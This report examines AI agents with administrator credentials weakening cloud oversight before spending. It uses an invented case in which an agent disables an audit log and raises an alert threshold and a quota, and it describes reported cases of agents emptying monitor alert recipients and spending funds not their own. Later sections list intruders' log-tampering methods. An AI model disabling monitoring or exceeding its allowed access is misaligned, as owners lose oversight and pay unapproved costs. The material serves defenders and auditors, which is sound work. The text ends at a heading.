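# AI agents disabling audit logs, budget alerts and spending caps

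## What logs, alerts and caps do, and how an agent comes to control them

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by running commands and calling outside services. Companies now let agents work inside cloud accounts, where a customer rents computers, storage and AI models from a provider and pays for what it uses. The account's settings let its owner monitor and limit that use through logs of actions, alerts about spending, and caps on how much the account can use. An agent with administrative access has permission to change the account's settings, including who may do what and what the provider records, so it may be able to change these controls too. The failure this report examines is an agent weakening the controls before it acquires computing power or spends money.

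Take an invented engineering firm that runs airflow simulations. At nine on a Friday evening an engineer tells an agent to finish a batch of them by nine on Monday morning and, to save time, gives it an administrator's credentials. The firm's account has an audit log, an email alert at $2,000 of monthly spending and a quota of 100 processors, which is too few to finish the batch by Monday. The agent then takes four steps:

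1. It turns off the audit log.
2. It raises the threshold of the spending alert from $2,000 to $50,000.
3. It raises the quota from 100 processors to 5,000.
4. It starts machines with 5,000 processors and leaves them running.

At five cents per processor per hour, the machines cost $250 an hour, or $15,000 for the sixty hours until Monday morning. The simulations finish on time. Nobody at the firm receives a message, and the engineer learns the cost from the bill.

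### What each control does

An audit log is a record of who did what in an account, and when. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), CloudTrail keeps this log. According to AWS's *What Is Amazon CloudTrail?*, it records actions by users, roles and Amazon's own services as events. The log doesn't block any actions, but without it a firm can't establish afterward which credential started a machine, or that someone had changed the alert threshold beforehand.

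Without the log, the firm also loses its fastest warning. Log entries typically arrive about five minutes after an action, according to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*, though AWS does not guarantee the time. AWS's cost data can lag by up to 24 hours, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*. An alarm on log entries for new machines could have alerted the firm to the 5,000 processors when they had cost roughly $20.

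On AWS, some events are still recorded after the audit log is turned off. The long-term record depends on a trail, a configuration that delivers log entries to storage the customer chooses, and the customer can reconfigure it. AWS also keeps an unalterable history of the last 90 days of management events (mostly changes to the account's resources and settings), and changes to a trail do not affect it. An agent that stopped the firm's trail would therefore stop new entries from reaching long-term storage and disable any alarm that depended on them, but a record of the agent stopping the trail should remain visible for 90 days to anyone who checked the history.

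A budget alert is a message sent when recorded or forecast spending passes a threshold. It doesn't stop spending by itself, and it can arrive late. AWS updates its budget data up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns customers that costs may keep rising after the notice. If the invented firm had kept its $2,000 threshold, spending would have passed it after eight hours. A notice 12 hours after that would have reached the engineer on Saturday afternoon, when spending was at $5,000, and a notice a full day after would have arrived early on Sunday, at $8,000. Either would have saved thousands of dollars if somebody had read email that weekend and known how to stop the machines.

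Owners can attach an automatic response to an alert. AWS gives the example of a policy that prevents the account from creating more resources, and Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* describes notices that trigger a program that can switch off billing for a project. These responses cannot run until the same cost data arrives, and they depend on the same settings as the alert, so an agent that raises the budget amount delays both.

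A quota is a provider's limit on how much of a resource an account may use, such as the number of processors. It limits spending indirectly, because the quantity times the hourly price is the most the account can spend on that resource per hour. With the original 100 processors, the firm could have spent at most $5 an hour on them, or $300 over the weekend. The quota is the only control in the example that would have kept the bill small with nobody awake. It would also have made the simulations late, which is why the agent was under pressure to raise it.

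The firm has no spending cap, a limit that blocks further charges once the account reaches it. This is realistic for rented machines. *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ*, an article by 武井 from a Google Cloud reseller, reports that Google Cloud announced caps in April 2026 and opened them as a public preview on 27 July. Before then, Google's budgets could notify an owner but had no built-in way to stop the spending. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists only four eligible services, two that supply AI models and two that run a customer's code on demand, and each cap covers one service in one project. Running machines and storage stay active and keep accruing charges.

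Where a cap applies, it uses estimated costs at list price, before discounts, so it reacts sooner than an alert that waits for actual costs, according to Google Cloud's *Budget API overview*. Once the estimate exceeds the limit, the service accepts no new requests. Requests already in progress still finish, and the customer pays for any overshoot. A person or program with the right permission can lift the cap, which removes the only control that stops new requests at a set amount of spending. Google Cloud then does not enforce the cap again until the next month unless someone raises the amount.

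### Accounts, roles and credentials

An agent's credentials determine whether it can take the first three steps. An account groups a customer's resources, settings and charges with a provider. A role is a named set of permissions within that account. A credential is a password, key or short-lived token that proves a person or program may use a role. The provider checks the credential and grants the same permissions whether an engineer or an agent presents it. Administrators usually manage logs and budgets as well as machines, so an agent with an administrator's key can access all three, even if its task involves only the machines.

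Administrators can have different levels of power, though. Google separates projects, which hold resources, from the billing account that pays for them. According to Google Cloud, someone with permission on a project can edit that project's budget unless someone with permission on the billing account has made it read-only for project users. AWS lets a company group its accounts into an organisation, with a management account above the member accounts. A member account can see a trail that the organisation has set up but cannot modify or delete it. Similarly, an account's administrators cannot lift a policy set at the organisation level. Owners can also keep logs in write-once storage, where nobody can change or delete them until a set period ends. The agent in the example succeeds because its credentials are at or above the level of every control it meets.

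People often give agents such broad access because it is quicker. *Calculating How Much Access Your AI Agents Actually Have*, a blog post by JumpCloud, which sells access management, says that limiting access requires someone to map which systems, data and actions the agent needs, whereas a broad credential works at once and usually nobody narrows it later. An opinion piece in SC Media adds that a long-lived key gives an agent all of the key's privileges for every task, however small.

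An agent that works under an employee's identity or through a shared account also inherits the permissions of that identity or account. In a January 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, nearly three-quarters of the 228 respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. Aembit, which sells access controls for software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The survey is decent evidence of what IT and security staff believe, but much weaker evidence of what permissions agents hold. Similarly, *Global CISO Insights 2026*, from another vendor, Okta, reports that fewer than half of more than 300 security executives could confidently say where their agents were, what those agents could access or what they had authority to do.

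An agent that builds infrastructure needs some broad access. It has to create machines, networks and databases, and a single request to build from a template can trigger further requests to several services, so its role needs rights over all of them. Building a server rarely requires permission to stop the audit log or edit the budget, and a careful administrator could withhold those rights. But the administrator would first have to work out which permissions the agent needs, and the broad credential was meant to avoid that work. In practice, the same credential tends to include both the necessary rights and the unnecessary ones.

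### Tampering, bypass and overrun

A surprising bill does not show that an agent disabled anything. Three different failures can produce it.

Tampering means turning off, deleting or loosening a control. In a case OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, agents emptied the lists of people who receive safety alerts, so a monitor kept recording but its alerts reached nobody (Zorz, 2026, *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*).

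Bypass means spending or acting by a route that an intact control does not cover. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes an agent that could not get test currency from the usual sources and, without changing any settings, spent some from an account that was not its own.

In an overrun, an agent spends faster than an intact control can react. InfoQ reports that an agent with full access to an AWS account ran up $6,531.30 in about a day, and that its operator found out from the card charge.

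The invented firm could have reached its $15,000 by any of these paths. The agent could have run the job in a second project that had no alert (bypass). With a larger initial quota, it could also have left every control alone and finished before anyone acted on the notice (overrun). The remedies differ. Moving the alert to an account the agent cannot edit prevents tampering but doesn't help when a notice arrives a day late. Faster cost data helps against overrun, but not if the agent can raise the alert threshold.

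MITRE's *Defense Impairment*, a category in the ATT&CK catalogue of intruders' methods, covers actions that disable or degrade security and monitoring tools. It includes an entry for cloud logs, and a related entry lists service quotas among the settings an intruder may change. But MITRE's definition assumes an adversary who wants to avoid detection, and an agent might loosen an alert for another reason, such as to stop it interrupting a job. It is safer to classify the agent's act by its effect, and to call it tampering if a working control recorded, reported or blocked less after the agent changed it.

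### What would count as evidence

A documented case of the full sequence needs evidence of a changed control, a later acquisition and a link between the two. Evidence of the change should include the setting before and after, and the credential used to alter it. A record of new machines or the bill should show that the acquisition came later. The link is the hardest part to establish. At a minimum, the original control should have been able to block or report the acquisition. If an agent stops a faulty log on Monday and starts machines on Thursday, with its owner's approval and within an unchanged quota, stopping the log did not help it get the machines. The agent's working notes, if kept, may show that it changed the control in order to acquire the machines, which would be stronger evidence.

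The OpenAI disclosure, also covered in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), describes a changed control but no acquisition. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) is too weak a source to support a claim. It reports that an agent spent an estimated $78,000 and deleted most of its logs in a setting with no caps or alerts. Even if every detail is accurate, the agent had no cap or alert to change, and if it deleted the logs after the spending, that would be concealment, which is a different failure.

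An audit log records the credential behind an action, so when people and agents share a credential, the entry does not establish which of them acted. According to the title of a Cloud Security Alliance publication, more than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent actions from human ones, though the same caveat about who paid for the survey applies. An agent that turns off the log also removes part of the evidence against itself, so a lack of documented cases is less reassuring than it would be for a failure that left its records intact.

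Five kinds of evidence bear on the question, and they support different conclusions:

- Platform documentation establishes what a given permission lets its holder change. It cannot tell us whether any agent has done so.
- Records of intrusions by people show the sequence in use, by attackers who profit from it.
- Theoretical work offers reasons why an agent with an ordinary task might disable a control before it spends.
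- Case reports describe what agents did in real accounts, often from incomplete logs or from a company's own account of events.
- Controlled tests let researchers repeat a situation and count how often an agent tampers, in environments that they built for the purpose.

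## What an administrator can switch off on the main cloud platforms

On AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, an administrator cannot switch off the basic record of changes to an account, but can change most other monitoring and limits, including longer-lasting copies of that record, logs of who read which data, and budget alerts. Quotas are a partial exception, because an administrator can request a higher one but the provider decides whether to grant it.

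The table shows the default position as of late 2026. "Administrator" means an AWS role with full permissions, the owner of a Google Cloud project, or the owner of an Azure subscription (roughly Azure's equivalent of an account). A diagnostic setting is an Azure rule that copies log entries to a destination the customer chooses.

| Control | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on log | CloudTrail event history, kept 90 days. Nobody in the account can stop or edit it. | Admin Activity logs, kept 400 days. Nobody in the project can stop or edit them. | Activity log, kept 90 days. Nobody in the subscription can stop or edit it. |
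| Optional logs | Trails. None exist by default. Files stay until the owner deletes them. An administrator can stop, narrow or delete a trail. | Data Access logs. Mostly off by default, and kept 30 days unless the owner changes that. An administrator can turn them off. | Copies made by a diagnostic setting. None exist by default, and retention depends on the destination. An administrator or contributor can delete the setting. |
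| Budget alert | An administrator can edit or delete it. | A billing administrator can edit it. So can a project owner, for that project's budget, unless it is read-only. | An administrator, contributor or cost management contributor can edit or delete it. |
| Automatic response to an alert | Can block new resources or stop chosen machines. | Can trigger a program that switches off billing. | Can trigger an automated task. |
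| Spending cap | Only for some new customers. The project owner can raise or remove it. | Only for four services. Anyone with the right budget permission can lift it. | Only on subscriptions that come with free credit. |
| Quota increase | An administrator can request one. AWS approves some automatically and reviews others. | An administrator or editor can request one. Google approves some automatically and reviews others. | An administrator or contributor can request one. Microsoft approves some automatically and reviews others. |

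### Logs

The always-on records cover changes to resources and settings, but mostly leave out what people and programs do with the data inside them. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, CloudTrail's event history contains no data events, which are actions on the contents of a resource, such as deleting a single file from storage.

The history is also hard to search. AWS divides its service into regions, geographic areas where it runs data centres, and keeps each event in the region where it happened. A search covers one account and one region at a time, and can filter on one attribute and a time range. If an agent started machines in a region its owner had never used, that region's history would record each start, but the owner would have to think to look there.

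A trail can cover more than the history, and an administrator chooses what it records. It can log all management events, only those that read settings, or only those that change them. With the read-only setting, the trail keeps delivering files, but without entries for new machines or edited budgets. If the trail recorded those entries before, switching to read-only would count as tampering, even though a check that logging is on would still pass.

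Audit logs can have gaps even when nobody tampers with them. A trail created through AWS's web console covers every region enabled in the account, but AWS says that one created through the command line or by a program covers a single region by default. Agents usually work through the command line, so an agent innocently told to "set up logging" could leave most regions without a trail.

When an administrator stops a trail, the existing log files stay in storage and the customer keeps paying for them, according to AWS's *Turning off logging for a trail*. AWS can still deliver earlier events after the stop, and it does not apply the trail's filters to them. Deleting a trail is irreversible, according to AWS's *DeleteTrail*, but it also leaves the delivered files and their storage in place. If the trail covered several regions, deleting it stops logging in all of them.

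An agent would need to take a separate step, with its own permission, to destroy the older entries. A role that can edit trails but not storage can therefore stop new logging but can't delete existing logs. An administrator role typically has both permissions. The owner decides how long to keep the log files and can set a rule that deletes them after a certain age. AWS also offers a check that shows whether anyone has altered a log file since delivery, which helps an investigator but doesn't protect the file.

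An administrator can also stop new events from entering CloudTrail Lake, AWS's managed store for audit events, where some companies keep another copy of their logs. AWS closed the product to new customers on 31 May 2026, according to its *CloudTrail Lake availability change*, so newer accounts will generally depend on trails or on CloudWatch, AWS's general monitoring service.

Google keeps its always-on Admin Activity logs for longer, at 400 days. These logs cover actions such as creating a machine or changing someone's permissions. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, customers cannot configure, exclude or disable them, and Google keeps writing them even if someone disables the logging service's API. Inventive HQ, a weaker source, gives the same retention period for System Event logs, which Google stores in the same place.

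Google's Data Access logs record the reading and writing of data. They are off by default because they can be very large, according to Datadog's *Cloud Audit Logging should be configured to track admin activity*. A project with default settings therefore has little for an agent to turn off, and little record of which data it read. If a company has enabled the logs, the project's settings determine which kinds of access Google records. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* says that actions that both touch data and change a setting still produce an Admin Activity entry. An agent that turned off the Data Access logs would therefore hide which data it read, but the Admin Activity log would still show what it built.

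Azure's activity log is closer to AWS's event history. According to the security vendor Trend Micro, Azure deletes entries after 90 days by default, and customers who want to keep them longer have to export them. The University of Illinois' *What is logged in Azure and how long are the logs retained?* gives the university's users the same advice. Trend Micro lists three places a diagnostic setting can send the entries: Azure's log-analysis service, which can keep them for up to two years, ordinary storage for the long term, and a service that forwards them outside Azure.

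Deleting a diagnostic setting stops the copying. It does not delete the logs already in storage, according to Microsoft's *Migrate from diagnostic settings storage retention to Azure Storage lifecycle management*, in the edition for Azure's China service. Microsoft used to let customers set the retention period inside the diagnostic setting, but according to its *Create diagnostic settings in Azure Monitor*, they must now set it on the storage itself. This is a modest improvement, because a role that can edit diagnostic settings but has no rights over the storage cannot reduce how long Azure keeps the entries it has already copied.

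### Budgets and caps

AWS has a restriction that looks as if it should stop an agent from editing a budget. Every AWS account starts with a root user, which has complete access. Administrators are users or roles added under it. AWS's *Overview of managing access permissions* explains that these users and roles cannot open the billing console by default, even if their policies grant billing permissions. Only the root user can change this setting, so even users with administrator access cannot.

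However, the restriction covers the Budgets page in the web console but not the programming interface through which software reads and changes the same budgets. An engineer with an administrator role could be blocked from the Budgets page while an agent with the same role edited the budget from the command line. Accounts that a company creates inside an AWS organisation don't have this restriction by default.

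An agent could weaken an AWS budget alert without deleting it, most obviously by raising the threshold. It could also change the recipients, which can include up to ten email addresses and one notification channel. That could make the alert useless even if the threshold stayed the same, much as in the OpenAI case.

According to AWS, a budget alert on actual spending goes out only once per budget period, when spending first reaches the threshold. If ordinary costs trigger it on the 20th, it will not go out again that month, however much an agent spends afterward. Alerts on forecast spending can repeat, but they don't work in a new account because AWS needs about five weeks of usage data to make a forecast.

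According to AWS's *Configuring budget actions*, a response attached to an AWS budget can block new resources or act on particular machines and databases, and the owner can require a person to approve it first. The response depends on several settings outside the budget that an administrator can also change. For example, AWS Budgets needs its own role to carry out the response, which fails if that role loses its permissions, even if the budget is unchanged. A response that stops machines can also fail without any tampering if the machines belong to a group that AWS keeps at a set size, because AWS restarts or replaces them. For such groups, AWS recommends adding a second response that removes the group's permission to launch machines.

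AWS lets an owner deny specific users or roles access to a budget. This works against an agent with a narrow role, but less well against an administrator, who can usually edit the permissions unless the denial comes from an organisation-level policy.

True caps are new, and AWS and Google have limited them in different ways. AWS launched its cap on 16 September 2026, some weeks after Google, according to Willison's *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (2026). The AWS cap, called a spend limit, is part of a new sign-up process that AWS is gradually rolling out to new customers. It covers a project, which here means one AWS account plus settings for sharing it, according to Help Net Security's *AWS's new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026). When spending reaches the limit, AWS pauses the whole project.

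According to AWS, everyone with access to the project can see the spending limit, but only project owners can manage it. An owner can raise the limit at any time or remove it, and either change takes effect immediately. After the limit is removed, AWS no longer monitors the project's costs or takes early action to control them. Whether an owner's agent can change the limit therefore depends on whether it works with the owner's login or one with fewer permissions.

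The new process makes an agent likely to use the owner's login. Help Net Security describes a trial by Micah Walter, a solutions architect at AWS, who pasted a block of text from the first screen into his coding agent. Within moments, the agent had logged him in and installed AWS's command-line tools. It then built and deployed a small service. Walter never wrote a permission rule, because AWS's tools and the agent automatically set up access between the service's parts. Help Net Security advises anyone reviewing such an account to check those permissions rather than assume that a person chose them.

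None of this shows that Walter's agent could have changed his spend limit. AWS's instructions for changing a spend limit use a settings page on the web, but AWS also classes spend limits as a type of budget, and budgets have a programming interface. An owner who relies on the limit should test whether the agent's credentials can change it.

New AWS customers may have another limit that they did not set. On AWS's free plan, customers pay nothing until they upgrade to a paid plan, and the plan ends after six months or when the credits run out, according to InfoQ's *AWS Introduces New Risk-Free Account Plan with Enhanced Free Credits* (2025). An agent in such an account can use up the credits but cannot run up a bill unless somebody upgrades, which under the new sign-up process means adding a payment method.

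Google's spending caps left preview in the autumn. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) reports that they still cover only the same four services. The general release added an API, which should help a company that wants the same cap on hundreds of projects. The API presumably also lets an agent with budget permissions change a cap directly.

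Azure offers a hard spending limit only on subscriptions that come with free credit. Pay-as-you-go subscriptions have budgets and alerts but no hard limit.

Willison argues that providers should turn hard caps on by default and let customers remove them with a clearly worded checkbox. He expects that most businesses would rather have their application return errors than get a surprise bill of $10,000 or more. This default would protect the many owners who never set a limit. It would give less protection against an agent with administrative access, which might be able to tick the box.

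### Quotas

An administrator needs the provider's agreement to raise a quota. On AWS, the ready-made policy ServiceQuotasFullAccess, which AWS describes as full administrative control of the quota service, includes the right to request an increase. A role with full permissions also has this right.

AWS approves requests to raise quotas on users and roles within minutes if they don't exceed a fixed maximum, and opens a support case if they do. Processor quotas seem to work similarly, with automatic approval for modest increases and review for large ones, although a customer can't be sure in advance which a request will get. Google and Microsoft also approve some requests automatically and review others.

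This makes the third step of the invented example the least certain. The agent was trying to go from 100 processors to 5,000 on a Friday night. AWS might well have opened a case to review the request, and the case might still have been open on Monday. But approval wouldn't mean that the owner had consented, because the reviewer would see a request from a paying customer with valid credentials and would have no particular reason to suspect that the engineer hadn't made it.

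Quotas also usually apply to each region separately. The earlier calculation, in which a quota of 100 processors limited spending to $5 an hour, assumed that the agent stayed in one region. If the same quota applied in ten regions, the agent could run 1,000 processors for $50 an hour, or $3,000 over the weekend, without changing any setting. An owner who watched only for quota requests would miss this bypass.

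### Limits on AI model use

An agent may not need machines to get more computing power, because it can pay to use another AI model by the request. Google's caps cover this well, since two of the four eligible services are the Gemini API, through which programs use Google's models, and its Agent Platform.

AWS added something similar for companies in December 2026. ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026) reports that administrators of Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that supplies AI models, can now choose which models each user or group may use and set a dollar limit for each. When users reach a limit, administrators can block further spending. These limits could work well on an agent that has its own user identity, a low limit and no administrative rights. An agent with the administrator's credentials could presumably set its own limit.

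OpenAI and Anthropic also sell model use directly. In 2025, OpenAI's monthly budget for a project was only an alert threshold, and requests continued after spending passed it. Anthropic let administrators set a monthly limit on a workspace, a subdivision of the customer's account. Both companies also sold prepaid credit, which caps spending unless someone turns on automatic top-ups. Either company may have changed these arrangements in 2026. The key a program uses to call a model normally can't change billing settings, so an agent would need an administrator's login or a more powerful key to loosen the limits. This separates use from administration better than a cloud account does when its owner gives an agent the administrator role.

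### One administrator role in one account

Suppose the invented firm opened a single AWS account several years ago, before the free plan and the new sign-up process, and left every setting at its default. It now gives an agent a role with full permissions.

This account has no trail, budget or spend limit, so there is almost nothing for the agent to tamper with. The agent can start machines up to the default quota, and the firm will learn of it from the bill. Because of these defaults, many owners may be exposed to a large bill without their agent disabling anything.

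Now suppose the firm adds a trail, with its files in the same account, and a $2,000 budget alert. The role can make these changes:

- It can stop, narrow or delete the trail, and delete the files that the trail has already delivered.
- It can raise the alert's threshold, change its recipients or delete the budget, through the programming interface if the billing pages are closed.
- It can request a higher quota, which AWS may or may not grant.
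- It can create further roles and credentials with the same permissions, which may keep working after the firm withdraws the first one.

The agent cannot stop or edit the event history, or give users and roles access to the billing pages. It also cannot lift an organisation-level policy, but this firm has no such policy because it has only one account.

The event history should therefore have an entry for each step: the stopped trail, the edited budget, the quota request and the new machines. AWS's quota service also keeps a list of past requests. If the agent deleted the trail's files, the firm would lose any older record of who had read or changed its data.

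The surviving log entries are fairly detailed. In an example from an AWS incident-response guide, an intruder creates machines to mine cryptocurrency. The entry for that request records the role and session behind it, the time to the second, the tool that sent it, and whether the user had signed in with a second factor. The investigators see that the request came 50 seconds after the session began and infer that the intruder had a script ready.

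As with any shared credential, those details might not distinguish the agent from an engineer. A session also carries a label that could identify the agent, but whoever starts the session can choose it. In another of the guide's examples, an intruder labels a session as a routine migration script. The label is good evidence only if the firm assigns it and the agent cannot pick another.

All of this comes from documentation, which describes what the role permits, not what agents do with it. The providers also keep revising their controls, as the 2026 caps show, and companies with a security team have often changed the defaults substantially. An owner should check the actual role's permissions before relying on any of this.

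The firm would also have to look for the entry before it expired. If the agent stopped the trail on Friday 6 November 2026, the entry would remain in AWS's event history until about 4 February 2027. An engineer who questioned the November bill in early December would have two months to find it, but an accountant who first noticed the charge in mid-February would find no record of the stopped trail. On Google Cloud, the equivalent entry for a changed setting would last until December 2027.

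## What intrusions by people show

Intruders switched off cloud logs well before companies gave agents administrative access. They usually used credentials stolen from an employee or a program, so their intrusions show what the permissions described above allow in practice. Security teams often classify these intrusions with ATT&CK, a catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE started in 2013.

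### How a method gets into the catalogue

ATT&CK sorts intruders' behaviour by purpose. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a tactic is the goal of an action, a technique is how the intruder achieves that goal, and a procedure is the specific way someone used the technique in a real intrusion. Some techniques have narrower versions, called sub-techniques. For example, breaking a victim's defences is a tactic, and tampering with cloud logs is a sub-technique.

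Anyone can propose an entry, but MITRE's *Contribute* asks for evidence that real adversaries have used the method. MITRE turns down methods that are hypothetical, have only worked in a lab, or have only been tried by security staff in exercises. An entry is therefore good evidence that somebody has used the method at least once. Readers can infer little from it about how often the method is used, because MITRE adds only some of the reported cases and many victims never publish anything.

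Until April 2026, MITRE's catalogue had one tactic, Defense Evasion, for both hiding from defences and breaking them. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes its split into Stealth, for hiding, and Defense Impairment (TA0112), for breaking. Tampering with cloud logs is now listed under Defense Impairment. Its old entry, T1562.008, dated from October 2020, and its new one, T1685.002, dates from 14 April 2026. The two texts are almost identical, so the 2026 date doesn't mean that the attack is new.

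The renumbering could mislead someone who counts past alerts. *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide from the monitoring software vendor Elastic, says that stored alerts keep their original labels. Stealth also reuses Defense Evasion's old number, TA0005. A firm that wanted every 2026 alert about a stopped log would have to search for both the old and new labels.

### The entries closest to this failure

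MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) covers partial changes to a log as well as switching it off. An intruder can remove the notifications attached to a log, limit it to fewer regions, or disable the check that shows whether anyone has altered the log's files. In Microsoft's office software, an intruder can also downgrade a user's licence to one without the detailed email log, which would appear in the billing records as a small saving.

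MITRE lists a hacking group and a tool as examples of cloud-log tampering. The group is APT29, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The tool is Pacu, which is used to test AWS security, and its listing shows only that it can restrict several AWS logs.

MITRE's quota entry, T1578.005 (*Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure*, 2023), covers settings that affect how much computing power an account can use, including service quotas, limits on the size of machines and the choice of regions. An intruder might ask the provider for a higher quota partly to stay hidden. If the intruder's machines used up the existing quota, the victim's own machines might fail to start, and somebody would investigate. The agent in the airflow example sought a higher quota simply because 100 processors were too few. MITRE names no group or tool in this entry.

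AWS's *Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure*, an adaptation of the same entry, adds a method that applies to Azure. An intruder with the highest administrator rights can transfer a pay-as-you-go subscription from the victim's organisation to their own, then use the victim's computing resources without generating logs in the victim's organisation. This is closer to bypass than to tampering, because the victim's log still works but no longer covers the machines.

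The acquisition itself falls under MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2019), which belongs to a separate tactic called Impact. One sub-technique covers using a victim's machines, most often to mine cryptocurrency. Another, in MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2024), covers using a victim's online services, including paid AI models. The intruder may have to switch the service on first, and the victim may be left with a large bill and a used-up quota.

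MITRE considers resource hijacking hard to prevent because it relies on normal features of the system. The owner of a cloud account can't simply forbid starting machines, because that is what the account is for. But a low quota limits the damage, so MITRE's view seems a little too pessimistic for cloud accounts.

Together, these entries cover most of the sequence in which an intruder weakens the log, raises the quota and takes the computing power, but they don't show one intruder doing all of it. MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2024), the entry on hijacked machines, lists fourteen groups, campaigns and malicious programs, and none of them appears in the cloud-log entry. APT29, the only group in the cloud-log entry, was targeting email. ATT&CK's tactics also have no set order, and MITRE notes a single intrusion may not include all of them.

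MITRE's April 2026 list for Defense Impairment has no technique for editing a budget alert, and MITRE's entries on quotas and hijacked resources don't mention budgets. An analyst could file an edited alert under the general technique for disabling security tools, if a budget alert counts as a security tool. The technique may be missing because intruders have little need to edit alerts that can arrive a day late. The April list may also be out of date. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October reports new techniques involving AI, and the part of the catalogue that covers companies' systems grew from 222 techniques to 227.

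### What intruders changed and what they took

APT29 is the clearest case of an intruder changing a control before taking something. According to MITRE, the group disabled Purview Audit, Microsoft's detailed log of activity in its office software, on chosen accounts before stealing their email. Mandiant, an incident-response firm, described the method in August 2022 and explained that the log records when somebody opens a message, so without it a victim could not confirm which mailboxes the group had read. MITRE's summary does not include how long the intrusions lasted or how the victims noticed them.

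*Disable logging*, a short list that the cloud-security company Wiz last edited in January 2024, links five incidents to disabled logs. In one of them, Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at the network-equipment maker Ubiquiti, used his own administrator access to copy gigabytes of confidential data in December 2020. According to US prosecutors, he also cut the retention period for certain AWS logs to one day. He then joined the team investigating the breach while anonymously demanding a ransom of nearly $2 million. Investigators traced the copying to him because a brief internet outage had exposed his home IP address. In 2023 a court sentenced him to six years in prison.

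Sharp's change would have been easy to miss, because the logs kept recording and only the older entries disappeared.

Two of the five incidents on Wiz's list, the intrusions called ScarletEel, come closest to the full sequence. Sysdig, another cloud-security company, described the first in February 2023. An intruder got into a customer's AWS environment through a vulnerable program, started a cryptocurrency miner, found more credentials, disabled some of the CloudTrail logs and copied proprietary software. However, the mining started before the intruder disabled the logs, so disabling them could have hidden the later theft but not the start of the mining.

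In July 2023 Sysdig reported that the same intruders had gained administrator access to another AWS account and tried to start 42 machines for mining. It estimated that the mining would have cost $4,000 a day. Starting so many machines at once drew attention, and the defenders caught the intruders quickly. Disabling a log is of limited use to an intruder who then acts so conspicuously.

Microsoft reported in the same month that mining in hijacked cloud accounts had cost some customers more than $300,000 in computing fees. It advised customers to keep unused quota low and to watch for unexpected increases. MITRE created its quota entry that September and credits two members of Microsoft's threat-intelligence team as contributors. Microsoft's report is probably the best public evidence that intruders raise quotas to take computing power, though it describes a pattern across several customers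 and does not follow one intrusion from start to finish.

Other miners leave the controls alone. AWS described a campaign that GuardDuty, its threat-detection service, first detected on 2 November 2025. The intruders used stolen credentials with administrator-like permissions. They looked up each victim's quotas and sent test requests to see whether they could start machines. Mining software was running within ten minutes of the first access. The intruders also changed a setting on the machines to block deletion, which slowed the victims' response.

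Cost data arrives too late for a budget alert to help within ten minutes. The intruders did not need to raise an alert's threshold, and they stayed within the existing quotas, so the damage was a budget overrun.

Intruders who steal access to paid AI models show more interest in logs than cryptocurrency miners do. In May 2024 Sysdig reported that intruders were using stolen cloud credentials to run other companies' models, which could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. Their software checked whether the victim was logging the text sent to the models. In a follow-up that September, Sysdig described intruders switching this logging off. The logs could reveal what the thieves or their customers were asking for, so the thieves had a reason to disable logging that a miner wouldn't have.

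In these cases, intruders have disabled logs before stealing data, and some have raised quotas before mining cryptocurrency. No case combines a disabled log, an edited budget alert and a raised quota with a later purchase of computing power, so the cases support a narrower claim than the catalogue's entries might suggest.

### Ways to weaken a log

*Blinding the Watchmen* (Festinger, 2026) demonstrates seven ways to interfere with logs on AWS and Google Cloud. Festinger works for Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. Five of the methods weaken the owner's record, and the last two in the table send log entries to someone else. A log route is the setting, such as a trail on AWS, that sends entries to storage. The ratings are Festinger's estimates of how likely each change is to be malicious.

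| Change | Permission needed | Effect | What the owner could notice | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the log | Control over the log route | New entries no longer reach long-term storage | The request to stop, in the always-on record | High |
| Delete the storage | Control over the storage | The owner loses old entries, and new ones have nowhere to go | On AWS, an error in the log's settings within minutes. Google waits seven days before it deletes a log store | Medium |
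| Delete the log route | Control over the log route | New entries no longer reach that storage | The request to delete, in the always-on record | Low |
| Switch to an encryption key that the owner doesn't control | Control over the log's encryption settings | On AWS, delivery stops. On Google Cloud, the owner can't read the log | An access error | Medium |
| Alter stored entries | Permission to read and write the log files | An investigator reads a false record | A failed integrity check, if the owner has enabled it | Medium |
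| Send another copy elsewhere | Permission to create a log route | An outsider can follow what happens in the account | An unfamiliar destination in the settings | Low |
| Redirect the log elsewhere | Control over the log route | An outsider receives the entries and the owner doesn't | Files stop arriving | High |

Festinger's study shows that the methods work, but it doesn't measure how often intruders use them. Under MITRE's rules, these demonstrations alone would not qualify any of the methods for an entry.

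Stopping a log gets a high rating because, according to Festinger, it usually precedes a larger attack. Deleting the log route gets a low rating, although it also cuts off new entries and is harder to undo. This is probably because administrators often delete routes they no longer need. If so, many alerts about deleted routes would be false alarms, and a firm might ignore one that an agent caused.

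Some of the traces also look like ordinary faults. When the encryption key on an AWS trail becomes unusable, the settings page shows a storage access error even though the storage is configured correctly, so an engineer could investigate the wrong problem. A trail that an agent set up may also lack the integrity check, because AWS turns it on by default for trails created in the web console but not for those created through the command line or by a program.

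### How defenders notice the change

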